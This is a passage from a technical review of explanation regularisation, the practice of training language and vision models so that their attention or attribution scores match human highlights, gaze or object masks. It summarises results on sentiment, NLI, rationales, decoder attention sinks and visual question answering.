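The word lists came from two existing sentiment dictionaries with about 170,000 words and phrases between them. Joshi and colleagues marked every word that appeared in either dictionary and treated the marks as if they were human highlights. On reviews from other sources, this worked nearly as well as real highlights, and on the reversed IMDb reviews it did slightly better, at 83.5%. For sentiment, the useful information in highlights seems to be mostly general knowledge of which words express a judgement, which a dictionary already contains. But on short artificial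 sentences that test specific abilities, most models trained with the lists failed more often than the ordinary model.

### Can a developer tell good highlights in advance?

Before paying for thousands of highlights, a developer would want to know whether they are worth it. Sufficiency seems like a suitable test. It is measured here as the drop in the probability of the correct label when the model sees only the highlighted words. If the drop is zero or negative, those words contain everything the model needs. Kamp and colleagues therefore expected highlights with low sufficiency values to bring larger gains in accuracy.

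Across the six datasets, the correlation between sufficiency and the gain was −0.49 for BERT. The direction was as expected, but with so few datasets the correlation was far from significant (p = 0.33), and the other models showed weak correlations or none. Within datasets, the researchers expected models to classify texts with low sufficiency more accurately, but mostly found the opposite. For arguments about new topics, BERT's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the 10% of texts with the highest sufficiency than on the 10% with the lowest.

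Part of this pattern follows from the formula. With two labels, if a text's sufficiency is 0.6, the model must give the correct label a probability of at least 0.6 on the full text, so its prediction is correct. If the sufficiency is −0.6, that probability can be at most 0.4, so the prediction is wrong. Values near zero are ambiguous, because 0.95 − 0.95 and 0.30 − 0.30 both equal zero. In the first case the marked words are enough for the model, and in the second it gets the label wrong with or without the rest of the text. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency measures how the unmarked words affect the prediction, and they propose calling it "contextual impact". Sufficiency doesn't show how much a model could learn from the marked words.

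Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, used a simpler measure, the accuracy of an ordinary BERT model when it sees only the marked words. They then trained a different kind of model from those above, in which one network picks out a rationale and a second makes the prediction from it, with a penalty if the rationale differs from the human one. They tested it on e-SNLI, MultiRC (questions about a passage) and FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia). The table gives accuracy in percent.

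| Dataset | BERT, full text | BERT, marked words only | Trained on rationales, basic version | Trained on rationales, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 73.9 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 73.9 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

The gain was largest on MultiRC, where the highlighted words alone gave better predictions than the full text. It was smallest, and not significant, on e-SNLI, where the highlighted words alone gave much worse predictions. This pattern is encouraging for the simpler measure, but it comes from only three datasets. The gains are also overstated because they come from the best of 72 versions (36 for e-SNLI), and the basic version did worse than ordinary BERT on two of the three datasets.

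The versions differed mainly in how they treated missing and extra words. On MultiRC, randomly deleting about 40% of the marked words removed their advantage over the full text, while adding the same number of unmarked words did much less harm. Carton and colleagues therefore increased the penalty for missing a marked word. In the best versions, the second network could also read the unmarked words, which were tagged as less important. The network often needs these words because human rationales can be incomplete. In one FEVER example, the claim is that a film company belongs to Warner Bros., but the human rationale leaves out the sentence that names the company's actual owner.

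Generous highlights might also help with an attention penalty, but a word missing from the highlights probably matters less there because the network can still use it through unsupervised attention heads.

Carton and colleagues also tried filtering the human highlights during training, skipping any from which the model could not predict the right label. Accuracy fell from 91.5% to 90.6% on FEVER and from 90.1% to 88.8% on e-SNLI, and hardly changed on MultiRC. They suggest that the filter left too few highlights to learn from.

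### Does a stronger model still benefit?

Stacey and colleagues also applied their method to DeBERTa, a stronger encoder. Accuracy on SNLI rose from 92.59% to 92.69%, a significant improvement and a record at the time. The penalty removed about 4% of BERT's errors but only a little over 1% of DeBERTa's, so having fewer errors to correct doesn't fully explain DeBERTa's smaller gain. This fits Hase and Bansal's argument that a model gains less from an explanation the more it already knows.

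The results from the four models Kamp and colleagues tested don't settle the question, because the models differ in training data and design, and the newer ones were often weaker classifiers in these experiments. BERT had the highest score without highlights on almost every task and also the most consistent gains, so a low starting score doesn't by itself mean that highlights will help. All of these models are much smaller than current language models, and two encoders are weak evidence for a trend.

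### Whose highlights?

Kamp and colleagues compared two ways of combining highlights from HateXplain's annotators. The union keeps every word that at least one annotator marked, and the intersection keeps only words that all of them marked. The union improved three of the four models more than the intersection did (22% against 14% for ModernBERT, for example), and Kamp and colleagues conclude that disputed words are worth including.

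Their figures don't really support this. The union's larger improvements come from lower starting scores, and neither rule produced clearly better classifiers. A model trained on labels alone never uses the highlights, so its score should be the same under both rules apart from variation between runs. For ModernBERT, that score was 0.50 in the union experiment and 0.55 in the intersection experiment, and the penalty raised these to about 0.61 and 0.62. Pythia went from 0.58 to about 0.62 with the union and from 0.62 to about 0.64 with the intersection. For BERT and GPT-Neo, the final scores were nearly equal under the two rules.

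Both rules also treat annotators as interchangeable. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) raises this problem in its title. A member of the group that a slur refers to may read the word as friendly where another reader sees an insult, and the two will mark different words or disagree about the label. If most of the annotators come from one group, the target mainly reflects that group's reasons. An accuracy score is unlikely to reveal this, because the test labels usually come from the same pool of people.

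## Can generative language models be trained in the same way?

A decoder writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, and it can classify a review by writing "negative" after it. The joint objective works for a decoder in principle, and Kamp and colleagues applied it to two small ones with mixed results. But a decoder's attention is harder than an encoder's to compare with a highlight, so most researchers who train larger models on reasons have the model write the reasons out.

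### Attention in a decoder

A decoder has no [CLS] token that attends to the whole text. Only the last position can attend to every word, so its row of weights must replace the [CLS] row. The model also predicts the label from this position. If the answer has several tokens, each has its own row and the developer must choose among them. Averaging the rows of all positions gives early words more weight, because more positions can attend to them. If every position in a four-token text spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see, the tokens' average weights are 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06.

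The vectors behind these weights are also different. In "The jokes are tedious, said nobody", the vector at "tedious" contains nothing about the words that follow it. The network can only combine "tedious" with those words at a later position, such as the full stop, so a token that no annotator would highlight may hold the evidence. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) replaced the prepositions before a target word with line breaks. In the decoder OPT-1.3B, this usually lowered the target's probability more than replacing the same number of content words. In LLaMA-3.2-1B it never did, so the role of such tokens depends on the model.

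Much of a decoder's attention goes to the first token, whatever it is, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. In texts of 4,096 tokens, the last token often gives more than half of its attention to the first in all but the bottom two layers, according to *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) says the first token becomes an anchor because every later position can attend to it, while it can't take in anything from them. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key and value vectors are unusually small. The key still gets a high score because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries. Because the value is small, a head that attends to the first token adds little to the result.

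Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that attention sinks are useful because they keep the network from mixing information between tokens too much. An attention penalty can interfere with this. Suppose the first token has a weight of 0.60 and two marked words have 0.05 each. The KL divergence from an even split between the marked words is 2.3. If the developer leaves out the first token and rescales the other weights to sum to 1, the marked words get 0.125 each and the divergence falls to 1.4. The difference of about 0.9 is −ln(1 − 0.60), which depends only on the sink's weight. A penalty that includes the first token therefore trains the model to move attention off that token, whichever words people marked.

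A more practical problem is that fast attention code computes the weighted sums in blocks and never stores the full table of weights, so there is no table to penalize. Developers can switch to slower code, often called eager attention, which *GazeQwen* (2026) uses to access the individual layers of a model with 7 billion parameters. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the tables of Llama-2-7B would hold about 17 billion weights. Developers can instead recompute only the rows for the last position, which hold about 4 million.

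Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total, compared with 144 in BERT's base version. Stacey and colleagues chose heads by training with each of 12 in turn, which would be very expensive here. Even for BERT, researchers don't agree on which heads and layers to supervise, as Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *BERT, are you paying attention?*

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) combine the heads by learning a weight for each one. They remove earlier tokens, measure how the model's output changes, and fit the weights so that the heads' attention predicts that change. They report that the resulting scores are about as reliable as those from methods that need many removals for every text. These scores might make a better guided attribution than an average over heads. But the weights are fitted to a model trained without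 an attention penalty, and training on the scores could make them less accurate.

### Training attention to pass faithfulness tests

In *IvRA*, Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2024) regularised attention in GPT-2 medium (about 350 million parameters) and Llama-2-7B. They used measures of explanation quality as the training signal, so they needed no human highlights. Their method learns weights for the parts of the query and key vectors, for the heads and for the layers, then combines all the attention into one score per token.

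They trained separate models for each measure. The loss for comprehensiveness amounts to

max(0, μ − ln(p_full / p_deleted))

where p_full is the probability of the predicted label on the full text, p_deleted is its probability without the top-scoring tokens, and μ is 1. If deleting those tokens lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.50, the loss is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. A similar loss for sufficiency penalises the model if the top-scoring tokens alone give a lower probability than the full text.

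The table gives results on film reviews (IMDb), sentence pairs (SNLI) and questions about a passage (SQuAD). Higher is better for comprehensiveness and lower for sufficiency. The trained rows use softmax for comprehensiveness and sparsemax for sufficiency because each did better on that measure.

| Model and explanation | Compr., IMDb | Compr., SNLI | Compr., SQuAD | Suff., IMDb | Suff., SNLI | Suff., SQuAD |
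|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, last-layer attention | 0.095 | 0.035 | −0.022 | 0.143 | 0.747 | 0.797 |
| GPT-2, LIME | 0.085 | 0.322 | 0.084 | 0.153 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| GPT-2, trained attention | 0.273 | 0.386 | 0.125 | 0.053 | 0.347 | 0.509 |
| Llama-2-7B, last-layer attention | 0.131 | 0.104 | 0.023 | 0.111 | 0.599 | 0.799 |
| Llama-2-7B, LIME | 0.179 | 0.355 | 0.123 | 0.099 | 0.400 | 0.645 |
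| Llama-2-7B, trained attention | 0.325 | 0.433 | 0.151 | 0.016 | 0.221 | 0.423 |

Trained attention scored best throughout the table, but the training optimised the same measures that the table reports. A model could lower the comprehensiveness loss by becoming less confident whenever words are missing, even if its attention scores became no better at showing which words it uses in full texts. Training on several measures at once gave worse results on each than training on that measure alone. For ELECTRA, a small encoder, comprehensiveness training lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 3.7 points, and sufficiency training lowered it by less than one point.

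Xie and colleagues used human highlights only to check their results, on the Movies reviews. Attention trained for comprehensiveness, a deletion test, ranked a highlighted word above an unhighlighted one 62% of the time, almost the same as ordinary last-layer attention (61%). Attention trained to help a student model reached 78%. Training attention to do well on the deletion test therefore did little to make it match human highlights.

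### Human signals in larger decoders

No published experiment appears to penalise a large text decoder's attention for departing from human highlights. Fu and Rizoiu's system comes closest because it is built on Llama 3.1 8B, but it uses its highlights to train a separate selector.

Herrewijnen and colleagues still used BERT and DeBERTa in 2026, and their results weaken the case for trying highlights on larger models. They compared human highlights with an equal number of random tokens, taken from outside the highlights where possible. Training on either often improved classification by similar amounts, mostly when there were few training texts. They suggest the penalty adds noise, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its training data. Stacey and colleagues had found that shuffled targets lowered accuracy, but they used far more training data, which makes memorising less of a problem.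 Human highlights did work better than random tokens at making models less sensitive to strong spurious features, which Herrewijnen and colleagues had planted by changing the punctuation in film reviews.

Some larger decoders have been trained on human gaze, but these models also take images as input. In *ChartGaze*, adding the gaze penalty raised the score on questions about charts from 65.4 to 67.9. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, in which shuffled recordings worked as well as real ones, used models with 4 and 7 billion parameters.

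*EyeMulator* (2025) describes using gaze data to train six decoders of 1 to 3 billion parameters on computer code. It gives some tokens more weight in the ordinary next-token loss, much as gaze-based rewards give some tokens a larger share of the reward, and does not penalize attention. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) proposes weighting tokens by attribution scores when training on human preferences, but only as future work.

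### Writing the reason as text

Generative models can learn from written reasons without an attribution method. The developer adds a reason to each training answer, and the model learns to predict the reason's tokens as it does any other text. *Beyond Labels* (2024) reports that Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B classified hate speech more accurately after training on labels with reasons than on labels alone.

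Two broader studies from 2025 found that this often makes classification worse. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, 2025) trained Llama-2-7B on 18 tasks, with 20,000 examples per task. GPT-3.5 wrote the reasons, and the researchers kept only those that led to the right answer. During training, the reason came before the answer. Accuracy rose by more than 40% on all four sets of maths problems and improved on science questions, but it fell on 11 of the 18 tasks. It also fell on those 11 tasks with other models and with other prompts for generating the reasons.

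They found that harder tasks benefited more, and fitted a line to predict the gain:

gain = 0.673 − 0.803 × accuracy with labels only

The paper prints a plus sign before 0.803, but that would predict a gain on every task, and the paper's graph shows the gain shrinking as accuracy rises. With a minus sign, the predicted gain is zero at an accuracy of about 84%. Many sentiment classifiers already do better than that, so the formula predicts that written reasons would hurt them.

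In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen1.5 models on Chinese tasks such as classifying topics and detecting an author's stance, with reasons written by another language model. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, averaged 73.4 on five tasks when trained on labels alone, 61.3 when trained to write the reason before the label, and 68.1 when trained to write it after. With 7 billion parameters, training the model to write the reason first still gave a lower score than training on labels alone, 80.0 compared with 88.5. The researchers looked for the cause in how the loss is averaged.

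Reasons are much longer than labels. If a label has 2 tokens and its reason has 98, the label contributes only 2% of the terms in an average over all tokens, so the model may not learn it well. Shi and colleagues therefore made two training examples from each text, one that asks for the label and one that asks for the reason, and used

loss = average loss per label token + average loss per reason token

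This gave 77.0 with the smallest model, better than labels alone. Mixing the two kinds of example and averaging over all their tokens gave 70.5. Shi and colleagues also report that adding reasons to the training data helped on tasks the model had not trained on.

Language models wrote the reasons in both studies, so neither shows how well human reasons would work. Training on written reasons also does not meet the main aim of explanation regularisation, because the loss rewards the model for producing certain words without constraining which input words determine the label. A model can learn to write "the pacing is miserable" while predicting "negative" from Marlow's name. The reason can influence the label only if the reason comes first, and even then the name can influence both. *Bactrainus* (2025), which trains Llama 3.1 8B to write an answer and then a reason, explicitly does not claim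 that the reason is "a faithful mechanistic trace".

### When the explanation is in another language

Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpretation*, tested whether decoders use the evidence they cite. They prompted Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, without further training, to give a label, copy the words that support it from the input, and explain the decision. The texts were machine translations of e-SNLI, FEVER and HateXplain into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. The models always copied the evidence in the language of the translated text, but wrote the explanation either in that language or in English.

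Comprehensiveness here is the share of predictions that change when the cited words are masked. Agreement is the overlap between the cited words and the human rationale. The table shows each measure averaged over the four languages.

| Task | Model | Compr., same language | Compr., English | Agreement, same language | Agreement, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Qwen | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
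| e-SNLI | Llama | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| FEVER | Qwen | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| FEVER | Llama | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| HateXplain | Qwen | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| HateXplain | Llama | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Asking for an English explanation lowered comprehensiveness in all 24 combinations of task, language and model, and the drop was significant in 19. The largest relative drop was from 0.58 to 0.10, for Qwen on FEVER in Hindi. Label accuracy never changed by more than about one percentage point. Agreement with people rose in 12 of the 16 combinations for e-SNLI and FEVER but in only half of those for HateXplain. For one Chinese post, for example, Llama cited the slur when explaining in Chinese but left it out when explaining in English.

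The models also kept their prediction more often when given only the cited words. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence had become a good summary, but that the prediction no longer depended on it. Asking for English may also have made the predictions harder to change, whichever words were masked. A model that never changes its label would have a comprehensiveness of 0 and would always keep its prediction on the cited words alone. Masking random words would help distinguish these explanations. The agreement figures are also rough, because for e-SNLI they depend on exact matches between the text and a translated reason.

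### Adding the signal without training

A developer can also put attribution results in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. In 2023, Krishna and colleagues used a smaller model to find the important words in a few labelled examples, turned those words into short reasons, and showed the examples with their reasons to a larger model. In 2024, Bhan and colleagues adapted the idea to small language models that explain their own predictions. This approach needs no human highlights and no access to the larger model's attention, but the reasons only show which words mattered to the output of the model that produced the scores. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* suggests that a developer could instead use attribution to find the prompt words that drive a wrong answer, then rewrite them.

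*Gaze Prompts* (2026) compares putting a human signal in the input of a robot-control model with using it in a training penalty. The robot completed 60% of its attempts after training with a gaze-based attention penalty, and 72% when the training and test images instead had a crosshair marking where a person would look. Removing the crosshair only at test time lowered the completion rate to 58%. With 50 attempts in each crosshair condition, the drop could be due to chance, but it suggests that the benefit came from having the crosshair at test time.

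Attention steering changes a model's attention weights while it runs. In *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2024), the user marks part of a prompt, and the method reduces the attention that selected heads give to everything else. Adding a constant δ to the marked words' attention scores before the softmax has a similar effect. For example, if only one word is marked and its weight is 0.10, setting δ = 2 raises that weight to 0.45.

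Dangal and Shakya used this second method to raise attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation in every layer and head. At the strongest setting, attention on these tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B, measured five tokens away. Predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, gains and losses roughly cancelled out in OPT-1.3B, and LLaMA-3.2-3B seemed to get worse. Adding commas at clause boundaries did help, but this changed the text rather than the attention. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, not how much attention they receive. Their result is only indirect evidence about steering toward a user's highlights, because they spread a small increase over many common tokens, while a user might mark a single instruction.

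## Do these methods carry over to images, sound and other data?

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, write that some of these methods may be useful only for language processing because attention-based language models are distinctive. They describe attention as a natural source of attribution scores for text, and add that a pixel means less than a word. Their experiments involve no text and no attention, so they don't test these claims. Liu and Avci designed one of the methods they list, a penalty on identity terms, for a network without attention. Tao and Shokri could still be right, but each of their reasons needs a separate answer.

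### Why images might be different

Many image models are convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across the picture and have no attention weights to train. Attention supervision is impossible for these models, but a developer can still penalise other attribution scores, as Ross and colleagues did with the grey patches on handwritten digits. Newer image models are often transformers, which do have attention weights.

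A single pixel also means very little. The word "tedious" suggests a negative label in almost any review, whereas a grey pixel could belong to a cat, a fox or the background. Networks combine pixels into edges and edges into shapes, so the features in their deeper layers are more like words. A penalty may still work on images, but this is a reason to apply it to units larger than a pixel or to deeper layers.

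People mark images by drawing a rectangle or an outline rather than selecting single pixels. A rectangle around a bicycle includes the road behind its wheels, so a target with equal scores throughout the rectangle would train the network to use the road. Text has a milder form of this problem, as in the twelve-word hotel highlight that included "but" and "was".

Tao and Shokri also question the attribution scores. They cite a 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that many popular saliency maps (images showing each pixel's score) fail basic sanity checks. One check replaces a trained network's weights with random ones. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learnt.

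Their last reason is that the label loss and the explanation loss can change the weights in opposite directions. If the label loss would change two weights by 1.0 and −2.0, and the explanation loss would change them by −0.9 and 1.9, the combined changes are 0.1 and −0.1, so the network hardly learns from either. But text models can also have conflicting losses, as Ferreira and colleagues found with rollout, and unreliable attribution scores, so these two problems don't explain why a method would work on text and fail on images.

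### Matching features instead of scores

Tao and Shokri's own method uses no attribution scores. They divide a convolutional network into layers f that extract features, a linear mapping layer m, and a classifier. Each training step has two stages:

1. The network predicts the label from the whole image, and the label loss updates all its weights.
2. The procedure blanks out everything outside the marked region and passes this masked image through f. It then updates only m, so that the features of the whole image become more like those of the masked one.

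The loss in the second stage is

feature loss = KL(softmax(f(x′)), softmax(m(f(x))))

where x is the whole image and x′ is the masked one. If a person has marked the pointed head of a fox, the mapping layer should learn to pass on the features of the head and suppress those of the body. The finished network needs no mask. Alternating the two losses would not by itself prevent conflict, because one step could undo the other. The main protection is that the second stage leaves f and the classifier unchanged.

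Tao and Shokri tested the method on three tasks with two classes each. The first two use simple drawings, one of triangles that point up or down and the other of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones. The third uses photographs of two bird species that differ mainly in beak size. To check whether the networks had learnt the intended rule, they also tested them on pentagons cut from the middle of the triangles and on the foxes' and cats' heads without bodies. The table gives accuracy averaged over 30 networks. With two classes, guessing would give 0.5. The gradient penalty is the one from Ross and colleagues.

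| Training images | Test images | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 triangles, balanced | pentagons | 0.713 | 0.596 | 0.833 |
| 50 triangles, one class 10% | pentagons | 0.573 | 0.570 | 0.799 |
| 1,000 foxes and cats, balanced | heads only | 0.846 | 0.822 | 0.916 |
| 1,000 foxes and cats, one class 10% | heads only | 0.834 | 0.824 | 0.825 |
| 60 birds | birds | 0.684 | 0.749 | 0.860 |

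The two-stage method did best in most settings, but it gave no improvement with an unbalanced set of 1,000 drawings of foxes and cats. Its results also varied less between networks. On the pentagons, with a balanced set of 50 training images, the standard deviation was 0.040, compared with 0.158 for networks trained only on labels.

Part of this advantage may come from tuning. For the drawings, the networks trained only on labels and those trained with the gradient penalty used a learning rate of 0.01. Tao and Shokri tried nine combinations of learning rates for their own method and used 0.001 on the balanced sets. They don't report a similar search for the networks trained only on labels, and a learning rate that is too high could explain why those networks varied so much.

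The evidence that conflicting losses cause the problem is mixed. When Tao and Shokri kept the mapping layer but trained on both losses together, accuracy on 50 triangles was 0.848, about the same as the 0.839 from two-stage training. Joint training was less accurate than two-stage training on 500 foxes and cats (0.796 against 0.874) and on 30 birds (0.545 against 0.777).

Marking regions is also not always worth the money. At their prices, a label costs 1.2 cents and a rectangle 3.6 cents, so an image with both costs 4.8 cents. With 50 drawings of foxes and cats that had both, their method did about as well as training on 500 drawings with only labels (0.750 against 0.754), for $2.40 instead of $6. With 500 drawings that had both, it did nearly as well as training on 1,500 with only labels (0.874 against 0.881), but for $24 instead of $18.

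This workshop paper shows that marked regions can help networks with two or three convolutional layers when images are scarce, but it doesn't show that attention-based methods fail on images.

### Relevance maps in an image transformer

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) trained attention-based attribution scores on images in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*. Their models split each picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and treat the patches as tokens, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patch tokens plus a [CLS] token. Such models often rely on the background. For example, cows tend to appear on green pasture, so a model may predict "cow" mainly from the grass.

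The attribution scores form a relevance map, which combines attention with gradients. For each layer, the method multiplies every attention weight by the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to that weight. It replaces negative products with 0 and averages over the heads to get a table Ā. Starting from the identity matrix, it then updates the map R layer by layer:

R ← R + ĀR

The [CLS] row of the final R gives the relevance of each patch.

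Suppose that in the upper of two layers, [CLS] puts a weight of 0.6 on a patch of grass and 0.2 on a patch of cow. The gradients are 0.1 and 1.5, so the products of weight and gradient are 0.06 and 0.30. The grass gets three times the attention but has much less effect on the prediction. If the product for the cow patch's attention to the grass is 0.5 in the lower layer, and all other products there are 0, the grass gains another 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15. Its total relevance is then 0.21, compared with 0.30 for the cow. The map therefore reflects some of the information that reached the cow patch from other patches, which top-layer attention alone would miss.

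Chefer and colleagues fine-tune a pretrained model with three loss terms. With their settings multiplied out, the total is

loss = 1.6 × background loss + 0.24 × foreground loss + 0.2 × confidence loss

The background loss is the mean squared relevance outside the object, which pushes that relevance towards 0. The foreground loss pushes relevance inside the object towards 1, the maximum. Its weight is low so that the model can use some parts of an object more than others. The confidence loss is the cross-entropy between the model's output and the class it already predicts. It keeps the model from classifying worse as its relevance maps improve, and it needs no labels.

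The masks that separate object from background came either from people or from TokenCut, a program that finds objects without human annotation. Three pictures from each of 500 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were enough. The table gives accuracy in percent for one of the seven models. ImageNet-A contains photographs unusually difficult for classifiers. ObjectNet shows objects against varied backgrounds and from different angles. The last column gives results for artificial pictures with rotated objects.

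| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | Sketches | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 81.5 | 16.0 | 35.1 | 35.4 | 39.1 |
| Gradient penalty, human masks | 81.9 | 18.9 | 38.1 | 35.8 | 41.9 |
| Relevance map, human masks | 80.3 | 24.1 | 42.2 | 36.2 | 46.2 |
| Relevance map, automatic masks | 80.4 | 23.0 | 40.8 | 35.8 | 44.8 |
| Relevance map, human masks, no background loss | 81.5 | 19.1 | 39.7 | 36.4 | 42.3 |

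Averaged over the seven models, training with human masks raised accuracy by 5.8 points on ImageNet-A and 5.0 on ObjectNet, and lowered it by 0.8 on ImageNet itself. Both gains were much larger than the variation between runs with different training classes. Classes left out of the fine-tuning improved about as much as the others. Automatic masks worked equally well on average. Accuracy on sketches rose by only 0.9 points, which makes sense if the method reduces reliance on backgrounds, because sketches often have none.

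These gains are larger than those Ferreira and colleagues found on text, possibly because a photograph's background is seldom part of what the label means, whereas the unmarked words of a review often contain valid evidence.

However, Chefer and colleagues report no control with random masks, so some of the gain could come from the extra training rather than from what the masks show. For the model in the table, removing the background loss cut the gain from 8.1 to 3.1 points on ImageNet-A, but only from 7.1 to 4.6 on ObjectNet. The comparison with the gradient penalty is also uneven, because Chefer and colleagues had trouble finding settings that worked for it.

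### Is the boundary the data or the architecture?

Testing image networks without attention can show whether attention is essential to this kind of training. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, ran their tests mainly on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. They compared four explanation losses on photographs that can contain several kinds of object, with a rectangle around each object.

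One of these, the L1 loss, pushes scores towards the maximum everywhere inside the rectangle and towards 0 outside it. This is much like splitting attention evenly over a long highlight. Their own loss uses only the share of positive attribution that falls inside:

share = positive scores inside the rectangle / all positive scores

If the scores add up to 6 inside the rectangle and 2 outside, the share inside is 0.75, whether the 6 is concentrated on the bicycle's frame or spread over the whole rectangle. Training raises this share without specifying which pixels inside the rectangle the network should use. This loss gave the best balance between the share and classification performance. Enlarging the rectangles by up to 50% hardly changed its results but made those with the L1 loss clearly worse. People can therefore mark images roughly if the loss doesn't treat every marked pixel as equally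 important.

With rectangles on only 25 images, or 1% of one training set, the share rose by up to 23 points while the F-score fell by 0.3. Penalising scores in the last layer worked for every type of network tested, which supports using deeper features when single pixels mean little. On ordinary test photographs, though, a larger share usually came with a lower F-score, because the background was still a useful clue.

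Rao and colleagues then used a dataset whose training pictures always show landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so the labels don't determine whether the task is to recognise the bird or the background. They marked either the bird or everything around it on 1% of the images, trained the network, and tested it on mixed pictures, where the background no longer reliably indicates the type of bird.

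The unguided network correctly labelled 43.4% of waterbirds pictured on land. Marking the birds raised this to 56.1%, and marking the backgrounds lowered it to 37.2%. The training images and labels were the same in both cases, so the marks must have changed what the network used. With the birds marked, the network still got almost half of these pictures wrong.

Both convolutional networks and transformers can therefore benefit from regions marked by people. The choice of attribution score seems to matter more than the data or the architecture. The scores in these image experiments measure an effect on the output, which attention weights alone may not do. But a change in the scores doesn't prove that the marks caused an improvement, as research on answering questions about images shows.

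### Do the marked regions matter?

In visual question answering, a model receives a picture and a question such as "What sport is this?" It can often guess the answer from the question alone, because some answers are much more common than others. A dataset called VQA-CPv2 makes such guesses fail by changing how common each answer is between training and testing. Two methods, HINT and SCR, improved accuracy on it by training the model's gradients to be larger for image regions that people considered important.

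In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated this training with the wrong regions. The table shows percent accuracy on the test questions, averaged over five runs.

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Regions people considered important | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| The opposite regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
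| Random regions, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random regions, changed on every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The small differences between the versions' results were not statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the penalty helps by making the model rely less on which answers were common in training. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and to 75.9% with SCR. On a version of the dataset where the same answers are common in training and testing, both methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

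They confirmed this with a penalty that uses no regions and pushes the score of every possible answer, including the correct one, towards 0. It reached 48.9% when applied to 1% of the training data.

Training on the regions that mattered to people had some effect on the gradients, so the model's correct answers depended on relevant regions more often than after training on the other regions. But 70% of correct answers with HINT, and 80% with SCR, still depended most on a region outside the three that mattered most to people.

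Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, replied with a method that does need the right regions. Its inputs are vectors for the objects that a detector finds in the picture. These are more like words than pixels are, since each one stands for something a person could name. Besides matching gradients to the marked regions, VisFIS trains the model to do three things:

- answer correctly when it receives only the marked regions
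- give all answers similar probabilities when it receives only unmarked regions
- keep its gradients for unmarked regions close to 0

The table gives percent accuracy on questions where the common answers differ from those in training. The marks for the first two datasets come from information about what each picture contains. The marks for VQA-HAT come from people who used a mouse to uncover parts of a blurred picture.

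| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.80 | 31.80 | 28.76 |
| Labels, with random regions hidden | 39.08 | 31.65 | 29.34 |
| VisFIS | 43.78 | 34.88 | 31.21 |
| VisFIS with random marks | 33.28 | 29.93 | 27.51 |

Random marks made the model worse than training on labels alone, so the benefit came from the information in the real marks. Accuracy also rose on questions with familiar answer patterns, unlike in Shrestha and colleagues' experiments. The gain was smaller for LXMERT, a stronger model, which improved from 73.76% to 74.83% on CLEVR-XAI.

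The two studies are compatible. Any training that weakens a model's memory of common answers can raise its score on VQA-CPv2, so even useless marks can help there. Ying and colleagues used a milder change in the answers between training and test, and their method trains the model to do more than match its gradients to the marks. Their versions of HINT and SCR mostly failed to improve on training without marks.

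Matching the gradients without the other goals raised accuracy on CLEVR-XAI by 4.8 points. The full method was more accurate still, but its explanations agreed less with the marks than those of the model trained on labels alone (a correlation of 0.23 against 0.29). When an explanation was faithful, the model answered correctly about 90% of the time if the explanation closely matched the marks and about 12.5% of the time if it didn't match at all. When the explanation was unfaithful, agreement with the marks had almost no relation to accuracy.

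This supports the case for checking faithfulness, although it doesn't prove that more plausible explanations cause correct answers. Ying and colleagues also tried supervising the attention weights directly. Early results suggested it didn't work, so they dropped it without reporting figures.

### Models that combine images and text

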